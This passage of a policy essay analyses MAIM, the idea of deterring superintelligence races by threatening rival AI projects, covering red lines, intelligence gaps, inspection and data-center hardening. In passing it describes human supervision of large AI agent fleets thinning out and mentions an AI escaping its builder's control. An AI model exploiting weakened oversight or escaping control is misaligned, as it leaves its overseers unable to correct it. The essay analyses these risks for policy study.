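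Mazarr has since proposed making restraint more attractive instead of making attacks more frightening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also suggests that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others have less reason to fear subjugation. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to work. As the table shows, a promise not to strike makes halting safer but also reduces s, so a state that wants to dominate has less to fear. Mazarr can accept this because he doubts that threatened strikes would stop AI progress anyway.

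### A threat that weakens near the end of the race

Mazarr also argues that if a state reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks, the state could use it to block the attack and so hold a "veto power" over the rival's strategy. If leaders believe this, a threat to strike gives them a reason to hurry, because finishing sooner leaves the rival less time to attack.

RAND finds a related problem in its model of mutual restraint. In each period until AGI arrives, the two states choose whether to comply with an arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret. Detection and punishment can keep them compliant while AGI is far off. As AGI gets closer, less time remains to punish a cheater, so the threat becomes less of a deterrent.

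To use invented numbers, suppose each month of punishment reduces a cheater's payoff by 1 and punishment ends when AGI arrives. With 24 months left, K is 24, and a 29% chance of being caught and stopped would deter a state that values success at 10. With three months left, K is only 3 and the chance has to exceed 77%, so the threat would be weakest when the rival is closest to finishing.

RAND suggests arranging early for what a state receives after AGI to depend on how it behaved beforehand. One version might promise a share of the benefits only to states that complied. But if a state that cheated wins, someone would have to make it honor the arrangement. Delaney's doubt about American promises also applies here.

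Mazarr's argument about a veto fits awkwardly with another part of his essay. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with no single moment that brings absolute dominance. In that case, no developer would suddenly gain the power to block every attack. A final dash would also bring a smaller reward, which would make it easier to deter but reduce the need to deter it.

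### What happened in tabletop exercises

No government has yet faced an open threat to bomb its AI data centers unless it stopped a training run, so the nearest evidence comes from games. The usual result of Abecassis's tabletop exercises was that sabotage slowed both countries' projects without halting them. He calls this a "stable dynamic," but it was not successful deterrence, because both sides kept building.

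He warns that the sample is limited, and he doesn't say how many games he saw or how many included missile strikes. The damage from an attack and the speed of recovery also depend on what the rules or the organizers assume. And most of the sabotage he reports was covert, while a threat can deter only if the other side knows about it in advance. The games are therefore better evidence of how players expect sabotage to work than of how a government would respond to an ultimatum.

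*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the technology and growth newsletter Faster, Please!, describes a different exercise, which RAND ran in six sessions in 2025. The participants, some of them former senior security officials, played the American president's top national security advisers. In the scenario, they learned that China had an AI system that was rapidly repairing weaknesses in Chinese networks, shutting out American spies. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, manufacturers and telecom companies, and nobody could be sure who was responsible.

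Many participants in the exercise wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before they lost it. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They knew that China might retaliate, but they feared a lasting shift in power more. The exercise suggests that officials who fear permanent inferiority are hard to deter, and officials in charge of a superintelligence project might feel the same fear. It can't show whether China would have stopped, because the participants played Americans.

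RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game designed to study when competitors would attack each other's AI projects and how their beliefs about timing affect the risks they take. RAND describes what it learned from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, and it is sensible to treat Abecassis's observation the same way.

### Steering a rival that won't stop

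Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to build superintelligence. A threat aimed at especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, could push the state toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend money on protecting its project that it could have spent on research. If it kept hardening its facilities while refusing inspections and talks, it would reveal its intentions.

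Steering is the most convincing part of their reply. Suppose a recursion is worth 10 to the builder, while a slower method that keeps people in charge is worth 7 and brings no attack. The builder then loses only 3 by giving up the recursion. With a K of 1, the builder would do better to switch methods if the chance of a successful strike exceeded 3 ÷ 11, or 0.27. For giving up the whole program, the threshold is 0.91. Steering also answers much of the argument from Rehman and colleagues, because a state that changes its methods doesn't lose its program.

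The builder must still trust that the slower method is safe from attack and that its rival isn't secretly running a recursion. If suspicion of a secret recursion cuts the value of the slower method from 7 to 2, the chance needed to make the builder stop rises to 0.73.

The argument about spending is weaker because protection can lower the chance of a successful strike. Suppose a state faces a 95% chance of one, with a gain (G) of 10 if its project succeeds and a loss (K) of 1 if it is struck. Carrying on is worth −0.45, so the state halts. If it can cut the chance to 60% by giving up a tenth of its gain, carrying on is worth 3, so it goes ahead and the threat only slows the project a little.

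Hardening has also become a less reliable sign of aggression since the 2026 drone attacks, because any large cloud company now has reason to protect its buildings. A refusal to talk or to allow inspections would be a more reliable sign. But Hendrycks and Khoja say confirming hostile intent would justify "sober next steps", which could mean more severe attacks. Better information may help a government decide whether to escalate, but it doesn't make the other side stop.

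They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. They may be right, but a state that wouldn't risk everything for dominance could still think it worth enduring this particular response.

### Testing Delaney's one chance in four

Delaney's estimate that MAIM has about a 25% chance of slowing AI by at least six months depends partly on his estimate of a 60% chance that the United States would back down after an attack. He argues that American voters care little about world dominance and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war, and that a settlement that left both countries powerful would still meet most American aims. A president could also save face by saying that the slowdown was for safety.

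He also sees reasons to doubt that the threat would work. Hawks might call a settlement a sign of weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might think China was bluffing. Or the United States might continue the work in protected or scattered data centers.

Delaney multiplies 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, "taking these three premises as largely independent". He doesn't need to assume independence, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, and such probabilities can be multiplied even if the claims are closely linked. The assumption would matter only if he had actually estimated each probability without assuming the earlier claims, which is an easy mistake to make.

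An example shows how large the error could be. Suppose the United States is disposed to back down in 60% of cases and China can tell which. China attacks 80% of the time when it expects America to back down and 30% of the time when it expects a fight. Overall, it attacks in 60% of cases, the same as Delaney's figure:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

But if China mostly attacks when it expects to get its way, and the United States therefore backs down after 80% of attacks, Delaney's total would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. An attack could also enrage Americans and make compromise harder. If the United States backed down after only 40% of attacks, the total would be about 17%.

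Delaney's definitions matter more. He counts the claim that China will attack as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. By his figures, the chance of that delay is therefore 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States then backs down. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States also backs down. Both numbers cover attacks ranging from hacking to nuclear weapons, not just missile strikes.

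The 25% figure also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best. Delaney notes that if Washington expected China to attack and expected to back down afterwards, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. China would then have no reason to attack, so the claim that it delays American AI by attacking would be false, even though the threat alone would have achieved what MAIM's supporters want.

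## How would a state know when to strike?

A government that fears attack might keep racing to build advanced AI but hide the work, so its rival would have to judge the project from outside. If covert sabotage turns out to be a mistake, the harm is fairly small, because the saboteur can stop and deny involvement and the victim can restore its files. A government can't undo or deny a missile strike on the wrong data center, so it needs much better evidence to strike than to sabotage.

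### What a rival can see

Analysts can find large data centers in satellite images and estimate how much power they can use. Measuring the power a site actually uses would reveal a little more. Chips training one model tend to work and pause together, and Meta reported in 2024 that this could make a data center's power use swing by tens of megawatts. A rival that could detect such swings might guess that a site was training a model, but not which model or how capable it was.

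From outside, a data center running an intelligence recursion might look like a busy commercial service rather than a training run. AI agents doing research spend much of their time writing code and text, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions does.

Chip purchases are another clue, but the United States is learning less from them. China needs an American license to buy Nvidia's H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can get legally, so Washington knows how many it orders. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As China relies more on its own chips, its orders reveal less about its total compute.

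Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that even an exact count of chips would be a poor guide to progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data matter too, and none of them is visible from above. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model cost considerably less than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

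Spies could fill some of the gaps. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because American AI companies have lax security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate. But China would have to watch at least a dozen American companies that are developing frontier models, often at several sites. Spying to check on a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its research. And a state that feared sabotage might spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

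### Missing a breakthrough or bombing a cloud service

Arnold warns of two errors. In a false negative, a state misses a real danger. For example, American intelligence might not notice that a Chinese developer had quietly adopted a powerful new model design. In a false positive, a state sees a danger that isn't there. The United States might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

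False positives could be common even with good intelligence, because most large AI projects are not bids for dominance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 large projects are secret recursions. An intelligence service that flags 90% of the recursions and wrongly flags 10% of the other projects would raise 14 alarms, of which about a third would be right:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 9.5) ≈ 0.32

The service could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If it then flagged only 1% of the harmless projects but missed half of the recursions, about 72% of its alarms would be right. A state that fears domination more than war will prefer the first, looser standard, under which two out of three strikes would hit a harmless project.

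A strike can also justify less risk of nuclear war when the state is unsure that the project is dangerous. In the earlier example of a strike on the five largest American sites, the limit was two percentage points. If there is only a 32% chance that the project is dangerous, the limit falls to about 0.6 points.

### Is an intelligence recursion a usable red line?

A red line is an act or development that a state says it will respond to. Hendrycks gives the example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which Abecassis quotes in an essay for MIRI.

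Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic had not fully automated this work. Whether such a fleet crosses the red line depends on how much of the work people still do.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where AI and people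 collaborate, or above, but none was at AL5.

These figures are rough. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic worked them out from internal records such as Slack messages, and that it acknowledges there is no standard method and using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

Automation has also grown faster than the pace of progress. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of that pace, even though the share of work that Claude leads rose more than 25-fold in six months. A rival that based its red line on automation might therefore think Anthropic was getting close to it, while one that based its red line on the pace of progress might see little to worry about.

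Newer evidence has not settled the question. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents produced, and employees were building tools to monitor the agents instead.

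In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to Anthropic's internal evidence. According to the assessment, much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge AI R&D acceleration with far less information.

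### Steps too small to bomb

The share of research that Claude leads rose by about four percentage points a month between February and August. No single month's increase would look like a reason to start a war. Even if the share reached 100%, a person would still be supervising, so the company could truthfully say it had not begun a recursion.

Supervision can also fade gradually. A company might have people approve every experiment, then only the expensive ones, and eventually just read a weekly summary. In one part of Anthropic's safety monitoring, an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further checks, and people see about 50 of them. The reviewers look for dangerous behavior and don't direct the research, but the example shows how few people a very large operation might need.

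Abecassis calls this kind of advance "salami slicing", which means taking what you want in steps too small to provoke a response. He adds that a developer can approach a recursion without aiming for one, because a model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how capable a new model will be, and they can keep improving it after training.

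If a rival set its limit at a number, such as 50% of research led by AI, it would depend on the company being watched to report that number, and the company could change the definition or stop publishing. The rival would also find it hard to explain a strike at 51% if it had not objected at 49%.

### Strike early or wait?

An attack on chip factories delays an AI project most early on, when there may be little evidence that the project is dangerous. The delay is smallest near the project's end, when the evidence is stronger.

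The table illustrates the problem for an attack that stops 90% of new chip supply. The delay is how far behind schedule the country's compute would be when the project was due to finish. It comes from the simple calculation used earlier, with compute growing threefold a year. The chances that the suspicion is right are invented. The last column is the delay multiplied by that chance, rounded to the nearest half month.

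| Time left before the project finishes | Delay if the suspicion is right | Chance that it is right | Average useful delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18 months | 20% | 3.5 months |
| 1 year | 10 months | 40% | 4 months |
| 6 months | 5 months | 70% | 3.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.7 months | 90% | 2.5 months |

With these numbers, if the attacker strikes six months before the project finishes instead of two years before, the chance of attacking a harmless project falls from 80% to 30%, and the average delay barely shrinks. Waiting therefore seems better, but the attacker would have to know when six months were left, and even professional forecasters have moved their estimates of AI milestones by more than a year. If the attacker waits too long, the developer may already have a finished model and copies of its weights in several places.

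The time a state has to respond depends on how long a recursion lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals "plenty of time to disrupt". Abecassis thinks a recursion could plausibly go too fast for anyone to identify and respond to it. In that case, a state would have to decide whether to strike based on a forecast, before the recursion began.

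Arnold describes how this could escalate. A state that thinks its rival is close to a breakthrough can attack or wait for better information. The rival knows this and may strike first, even if neither side has good evidence about the other. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger, too, on the race itself. That is a fair defense of MAIM as a prediction, but as a policy, MAIM still has to help states recognize the right moment to act.

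### Do red lines have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without exact limits announced in advance. They compare a vague red line to the word "reasonable" in law, which constrains people even though nobody has fully defined it. They agree that some red lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful to a rival. But they think continuing talks could make an ambiguous limit clearer.

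A builder that doesn't know how far it can safely go may become cautious, but this ambiguity doesn't help the other government decide whether to strike. The comparison with law also leaves out the courts. When two people disagree about what is reasonable, a judge can hear the evidence and settle the matter. But a state that bombs a data center has decided the dispute itself, and the victim may respond before anyone else can review the evidence.

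Hendrycks and Khoja say that when talks fail, early, milder attacks can show that a project has crossed a line. A cyberattack that halts a training run for a week would be a clearer warning than a speech, and if the attacker had misread the evidence, it would be much easier to recover from than a missile strike. The attacker might also learn something from the victim's response.

An attack works as a warning only if the victim recognizes it as one. The victim may mistake covert sabotage for a technical fault, or blame the wrong country. A cyberattack also gives the victim a reason to close the security holes its rival was using to monitor it, so even if the victim understands the warning, the attacker might no longer be able to see whether it complied.

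### Inspection and its circular problem

Inspection could provide the evidence that spying can't. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists measures such as verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. Arnold objects that AI-assisted inspection tools don't exist yet and might not be ready before AI passes the critical thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja think later research on verification is early but promising.

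METR's experience at Anthropic shows why inspection between rivals would be difficult even with good tools. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A Chinese inspector at an American company would need to see much the same information, so the evidence that could reassure a rival might also help it catch up.

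*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a rival for crossing a red line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it. If it needs inspectors to tell, it can't use the threat to get them in.

He says a state could escape this circle by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival accepts inspection. He expects states to resist this as blackmail, and any inspections accepted under such pressure would need very close checking. Two governments that both wanted inspections could also avoid the circle by agreeing to them, but their agreement would not depend on the threat of attack.

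### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would rather draw the red line at something easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. Few factories can make the chips, and the largest data centers are visible from space. A state could object to a data center years before anyone used it for a recursion, which would leave time for talks and make a sudden strike less tempting. He acknowledges that this would delay some of advanced AI's benefits.

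Such a line would have to stop fast-growing projects. If power at the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, someone would reach a limit set at twice the power of today's largest data center within a year. A limit low enough to be safe might require companies to shut down sites that already serve millions of customers.

Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. If efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could do nine times as much useful work after two years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. Developers could also spread their chips across smaller sites linked by fiber.

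Setting a red line earlier in AI development makes it easier to be sure that a rival has crossed it, but harder to justify a missile strike in response. For example, other states could easily verify that a building holds a million chips, but most governments would see that building as a business, and its size alone wouldn't make it a lawful target under the laws of war. Earlier red lines therefore seem better suited to a treaty with inspections and milder penalties than to a threat of bombing.

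### What the United States and China have discussed

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official American statement, which calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese one, which calls them the "AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean the talks are about AI vastly better than humans.

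On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This could eventually help them set red lines, since two governments can agree on a limit more easily if they measure capabilities the same way.

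President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's official news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

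If both sides keep the agreement, it would at least prevent an automated system from launching a strike on a data center by itself. It sets no standard for the evidence a person would need before ordering one. Public accounts of the talks mention no limit on automated AI research, no inspection of data centers and no promise not to attack them.

The incident channel may be more useful for avoiding a mistaken attack, because a government could ask about suspicious activity before acting on it. But so far, experts expect it to deal mainly with accidents and cyberattacks. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones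 to tell each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow.

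## Should states harden their data centers or leave them exposed?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) recommends that great powers build large data centers far from cities and agree not to fortify them, so that each side can still disable the other's AI projects. A government that thinks a rival might bomb its data centers would normally want to protect them, so this proposal requires restraint. Researchers at RAND have since argued for nearly the opposite approach, making AI infrastructure so resilient that attacking it would achieve little.

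### Why stay exposed?

MAIM deters only while each side's projects remain easy to disrupt. If a state buries its main data center, its rival may no longer be able to bomb it once the bunker is finished, so the rival has a reason to attack during construction, before it has good evidence of what the site is for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike today would lower the builder's chance of domination by nine percentage points, but a strike on the finished bunker would lower it by only three. A leader who waited for better intelligence would lose two-thirds of the benefit of striking.

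Hendrycks and colleagues think even rumors of fortification could cause alarm, so they want formal understandings against it. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. A state with a working missile defense might be tempted to strike first, because it could hope to stop the few missiles its victim had left to fire back. To keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation, the treaty let each defend only two areas, and a later amendment cut this to one, with at most 100 interceptors.

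Part of a similar pledge on data centers might not need a treaty. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground data center its rival tried to build. The digging would be visible to satellites for years, so the trigger for this threat would be much clearer than for a threat to sabotage an intelligence recursion. The commenter adds that other measures would need both sides to agree, and that states might even choose to keep their compute concentrated.

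Concentration would be hard to enforce, because companies also spread out their servers for ordinary reasons, such as cheap power and protection against fires. An inspector couldn't easily tell whether a developer had opened another site to survive a missile strike or to get a faster grid connection. A pledge that covered only bunkers would leave developers free to disperse instead, and extending it to dispersal would ban normal engineering. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that making American AI vulnerable enough to reassure a rival would be difficult, since the industry is huge, has many backups and belongs mostly to private companies.

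### How well does the missile treaty fit?

Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on weapons that could survive a first strike. The superpowers left their cities exposed but kept their retaliatory missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, which the 1972 treaty did not prohibit. Under MAIM, states would leave exposed the projects that a rival most wants to destroy.

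A supporter of MAIM could reply that a superintelligence project is more like a missile shield than a missile in a silo, because a project that survives an attack might let its owner dominate everyone, while a surviving missile lets its owner hit back. The reply works if superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. If Fearon is right that it wouldn't, a protected data center is not much of a threat, and leaving it exposed mainly makes it easier to attack.

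The treaty also required the superpowers to give up very little. Mueller points out that they were vulnerable mostly because missiles are hard to stop and a few warheads can do enormous damage. A pledge on data centers would require states to forgo backups and dispersal, which do work, so cheating would be more tempting. Even the missile treaty lasted only until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build more defenses.

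China would have particular reason to refuse to leave its data centers exposed. They are easier for a rival to reach, so China would give up more by not protecting them.

### Other people who might attack

A data center left exposed to attack by a great power is also exposed to weaker attackers. Mueller writes that most of his analysis also applies to other states, non-state groups and even AI companies that might attack their competitors. The 2026 drone strikes showed that an attacker within range doesn't need advanced missiles.

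To guard against terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep advanced chips away from rogue groups and to make model weights much more secure. But security that keeps out thieves also hinders a rival's spies and saboteurs, and the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on espionage and sabotage. The paper also recommends that states get better at hacking AI projects so that they can avoid using missiles. Together, these recommendations require security that can stop terrorists but not a great power.

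A narrower pledge might help, one that allows guards, jammers and short-range guns against drones but rules out bunkers and defenses against long-range missiles. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty made a similar distinction by limiting defenses against missiles but not against aircraft. A great power could still destroy the site, but the local defenses would block smaller, less alarming attacks and leave it with only the heavy weapons that the victim is most likely to mistake for a nuclear attack.

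Another possibility is a joint off-switch, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention without describing how it would work. If two governments could each shut down the other's most dangerous projects remotely, they could protect their data centers against everyone else. But each would have to give its rival control over its most valuable machines, and trust that hackers couldn't use the switches and that the rival hadn't disabled the one on its own machines.

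### Does a remote site make a strike more likely?

During the Cold War, the superpowers placed missile silos far from major cities. Hendrycks and colleagues want to apply the same principle, "city avoidance", to large data centers. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, and the victim's government would face less pressure to retaliate heavily.

These advantages also mean that the attacker has less to lose from a strike. Mueller describes the reverse approach, in which a state puts likely targets near civilians so that an attacker expects a strong reaction. He gives it as an example of how states make limited threats believable, not as advice. A government could hardly adopt it openly, because the laws of war forbid using civilians to shield a military target.

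The table uses invented numbers to show how remote siting could save lives in the strike itself but raise the overall risk of nuclear war.

| | Site near a city | Remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strike | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that it leads to nuclear war | 3% | 1% |
| Average deaths from the strike itself | 50 | 10 |
| Overall chance of nuclear war | 0.15% | 0.20% |

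In this example, moving the site makes a strike four times as likely, but each strike is only a third as likely to lead to nuclear war. If the chance of a strike rose to 10% instead of 20%, the overall risk of nuclear war would fall to 0.10%, and the remote site would be better on both counts. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A supporter of MAIM might argue that a more believable threat would stop some projects before anyone had to attack them, though a state that expects an enormous prize may continue despite the threat.

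Remote siting is at least practical, because training doesn't have to happen near customers and developers already look for cheap land and power. Even a rule that applied only to new buildings would soon matter, because most of the compute a country will have in two years hasn't been installed yet.

### RAND's Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) presents RAND's most direct alternative to mutual exposure. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can absorb it and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller worry that states will race recklessly toward AGI because each expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

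The strategy calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would disrupt American progress less, and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. If both efforts succeeded, a rival would gain less by attacking, and the United States would have less to fear from coming second. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep as many options as possible open for future leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it.

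Mueller's earlier chapter lists ways to make an attack on AI less likely to succeed: intercepting the attack, hiding or disguising the target, strengthening it, or keeping enough spare capacity to recover. Each kind of target needs a different defense. A thick roof might save chips from a bomb, but it won't stop a hacker or someone bribing an engineer. Partial protection may be worth little, because the attacker can attack whichever weak point remains.

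The state also has to pay for protection whether or not anyone attacks, whereas a threat to retaliate is expensive mainly if the state carries it out. Protective measures such as tighter security and duplicated equipment can also slow AI development. Mueller expects private companies to resist such sacrifices unless the government convinces them that the danger is real.

Resilience also won't deter every attack. Mueller notes that when an attack has little downside for the attacker, even a tiny chance of success may justify trying it. If the benefit of stopping a project is 1,000 times the downside of an attempt, any chance of success above 0.1% is enough. Hacking can have that little downside, but a missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival can't, because it risks war. Resilience should therefore discourage missile strikes much more than hacking.

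The United States already has some of this protection. Its AI industry is so large and varied that Mueller thinks it would be hard to attack effectively. Extra spending might therefore do the most good at chip factories and other places where one loss would affect every developer.

### Would a rival see preparation for a race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats fortification as a sign that a state may be planning to dominate. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, raises a similar objection to Rideout, arguing that Beijing might see hardened American infrastructure as preparation for a technological breakout, even if Washington meant it defensively.

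Frelinger and Mueller deny that Rideout is a plan for winning, but a suspicious government wouldn't take their word for it. Mueller's chapter has a better answer, based on the "security dilemma," in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when the same weapons can defend or attack. Most measures that protect AI infrastructure give a state little power to attack anyone, so he thinks they should cause less alarm than new missiles or bombers.

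That is true of the walls and backup generators, but the concern behind MAIM is what the AI inside could do. A bunker protects a bid for dominance just as well as it protects a bank's records. Mueller himself warns that foreign governments can nearly always find actions that fit their existing suspicions, and that they trust actions more than words. The second part of Rideout could also cause alarm, because programs to counter Chinese weapons would look more threatening than spare servers.

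A rival's reaction would probably depend on the kind of protection. Spare capacity that keeps hospitals and banks running has an obvious civilian purpose, but a hidden site full of the newest chips, with no customers, would look much more like a secret effort to use AI to build more capable AI.

A deeper objection in the same review is that Rideout assumes a state can recover from falling behind. If an intelligence recursion made a small lead grow faster than other states could adapt, surviving the transition might only postpone defeat. Backup data centers would also do little against a superintelligence that had escaped its builder's control, while MAIM at least tries to stop the dangerous project. Rideout is more likely to work if AI advantages build up slowly enough for other states to respond.

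### Mazarr's mix of restraint and resilience

The main element of Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is resilience, which for AI sites means hiding, dispersing, defending and hardening them. He also wants mutual promises not to attack, and he wants the United States to collect better intelligence on AI progress elsewhere, keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind, and keep the ability to retaliate in many ways.

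Promises not to attack and hardened data centers could support each other. If an attack would probably fail, a state doesn't need to trust its rival's promise as much. A state that has promised not to attack can also more plausibly describe its own bunkers as defensive.

Mazarr's call for concealment also conflicts with his other aims. He wants each side to be more open about its intentions and the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, but if both countries hide their sites well, neither will learn much about the other. He could reduce this conflict by dropping concealment and keeping dispersal and spare capacity, which still help when a rival knows where every site is. Mueller recognizes a similar conflict between protecting AI to deter an attack and leaving it vulnerable to reassure a rival.

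Much of the resilience Mazarr proposes is meant for the series of separate emergencies he expects advanced AI to cause, such as a terrorist group using it to make a pathogen, or AI systems causing harm on their own. It includes stronger cybersecurity, disaster recovery, training for the public, and practice at running essential systems when some have failed. The proposal's biggest practical advantage is that this spending would be useful even if no great power ever considered bombing a data center.

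Mazarr and Mueller wrote RAND's original critique of MAIM together with Rehman, so the similarity between their proposals is not independent support for either.

### Hardening with a promise of massive retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational option, in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation against any attacker. They don't recommend this option. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines and escalation.

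Retaliation could deter a missile strike, because the United States would know who launched it. It would do less to deter anonymous sabotage, so hardening would have to protect against that.

"Massive retaliation" was also the name for the Eisenhower administration's nuclear policy in the 1950s. Critics doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war over a limited attack, and a rival might have the same doubt about an attack that destroyed only a few buildings. Mueller observes that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

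Wildeford and Delaney note that this strategy would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. That possibility would frighten China more than anything else about the strategy. Chinese leaders would see a rival protecting its AI, concealing its progress and refusing to rule out dominance, which is close to what states are supposed to attack under MAIM. The defender of MAIM who commented on their article thinks threats of all-out retaliation could plausibly undermine MAIM but would be destabilizing. If China decided to strike, it would have good reason to do so before the hardening was complete.

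### What governments and companies have done since the attacks

Since the drone strikes of 2026, the operators and governments most affected have chosen to protect their data centers. Yandex is dispersing its equipment, Ukraine is putting data centers underground, and the United Arab Emirates is rethinking its AI data centers. Russia has ordered commercial operators to hold capacity in reserve, which comes close to treating private data centers as critical infrastructure.

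This conduct is the opposite of a pledge not to harden. It fits the resilience half of Rideout and of Mazarr's proposal, but not the whole of either, since it includes no mutual promises and no general plan for coping with a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

These cases are weaker evidence of what the United States and China would do. Russia and Ukraine were protecting ordinary services during a war, and the Emirates were worried about Iranian drones rather than a rival trying to stop a superintelligence. None of them had to consider whether building a bunker might provoke an attack on an AI project.

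Still, these measures could make MAIM's pledge harder to adopt later. Amazon and Yandex lost customers' data permanently, so other companies now have a commercial reason to pay for backups and dispersal. Insurers would presumably also charge more to cover a site that its owner had promised not to protect. A government that signed the pledge might have to tell those companies to stop, or even undo work they had already paid for.
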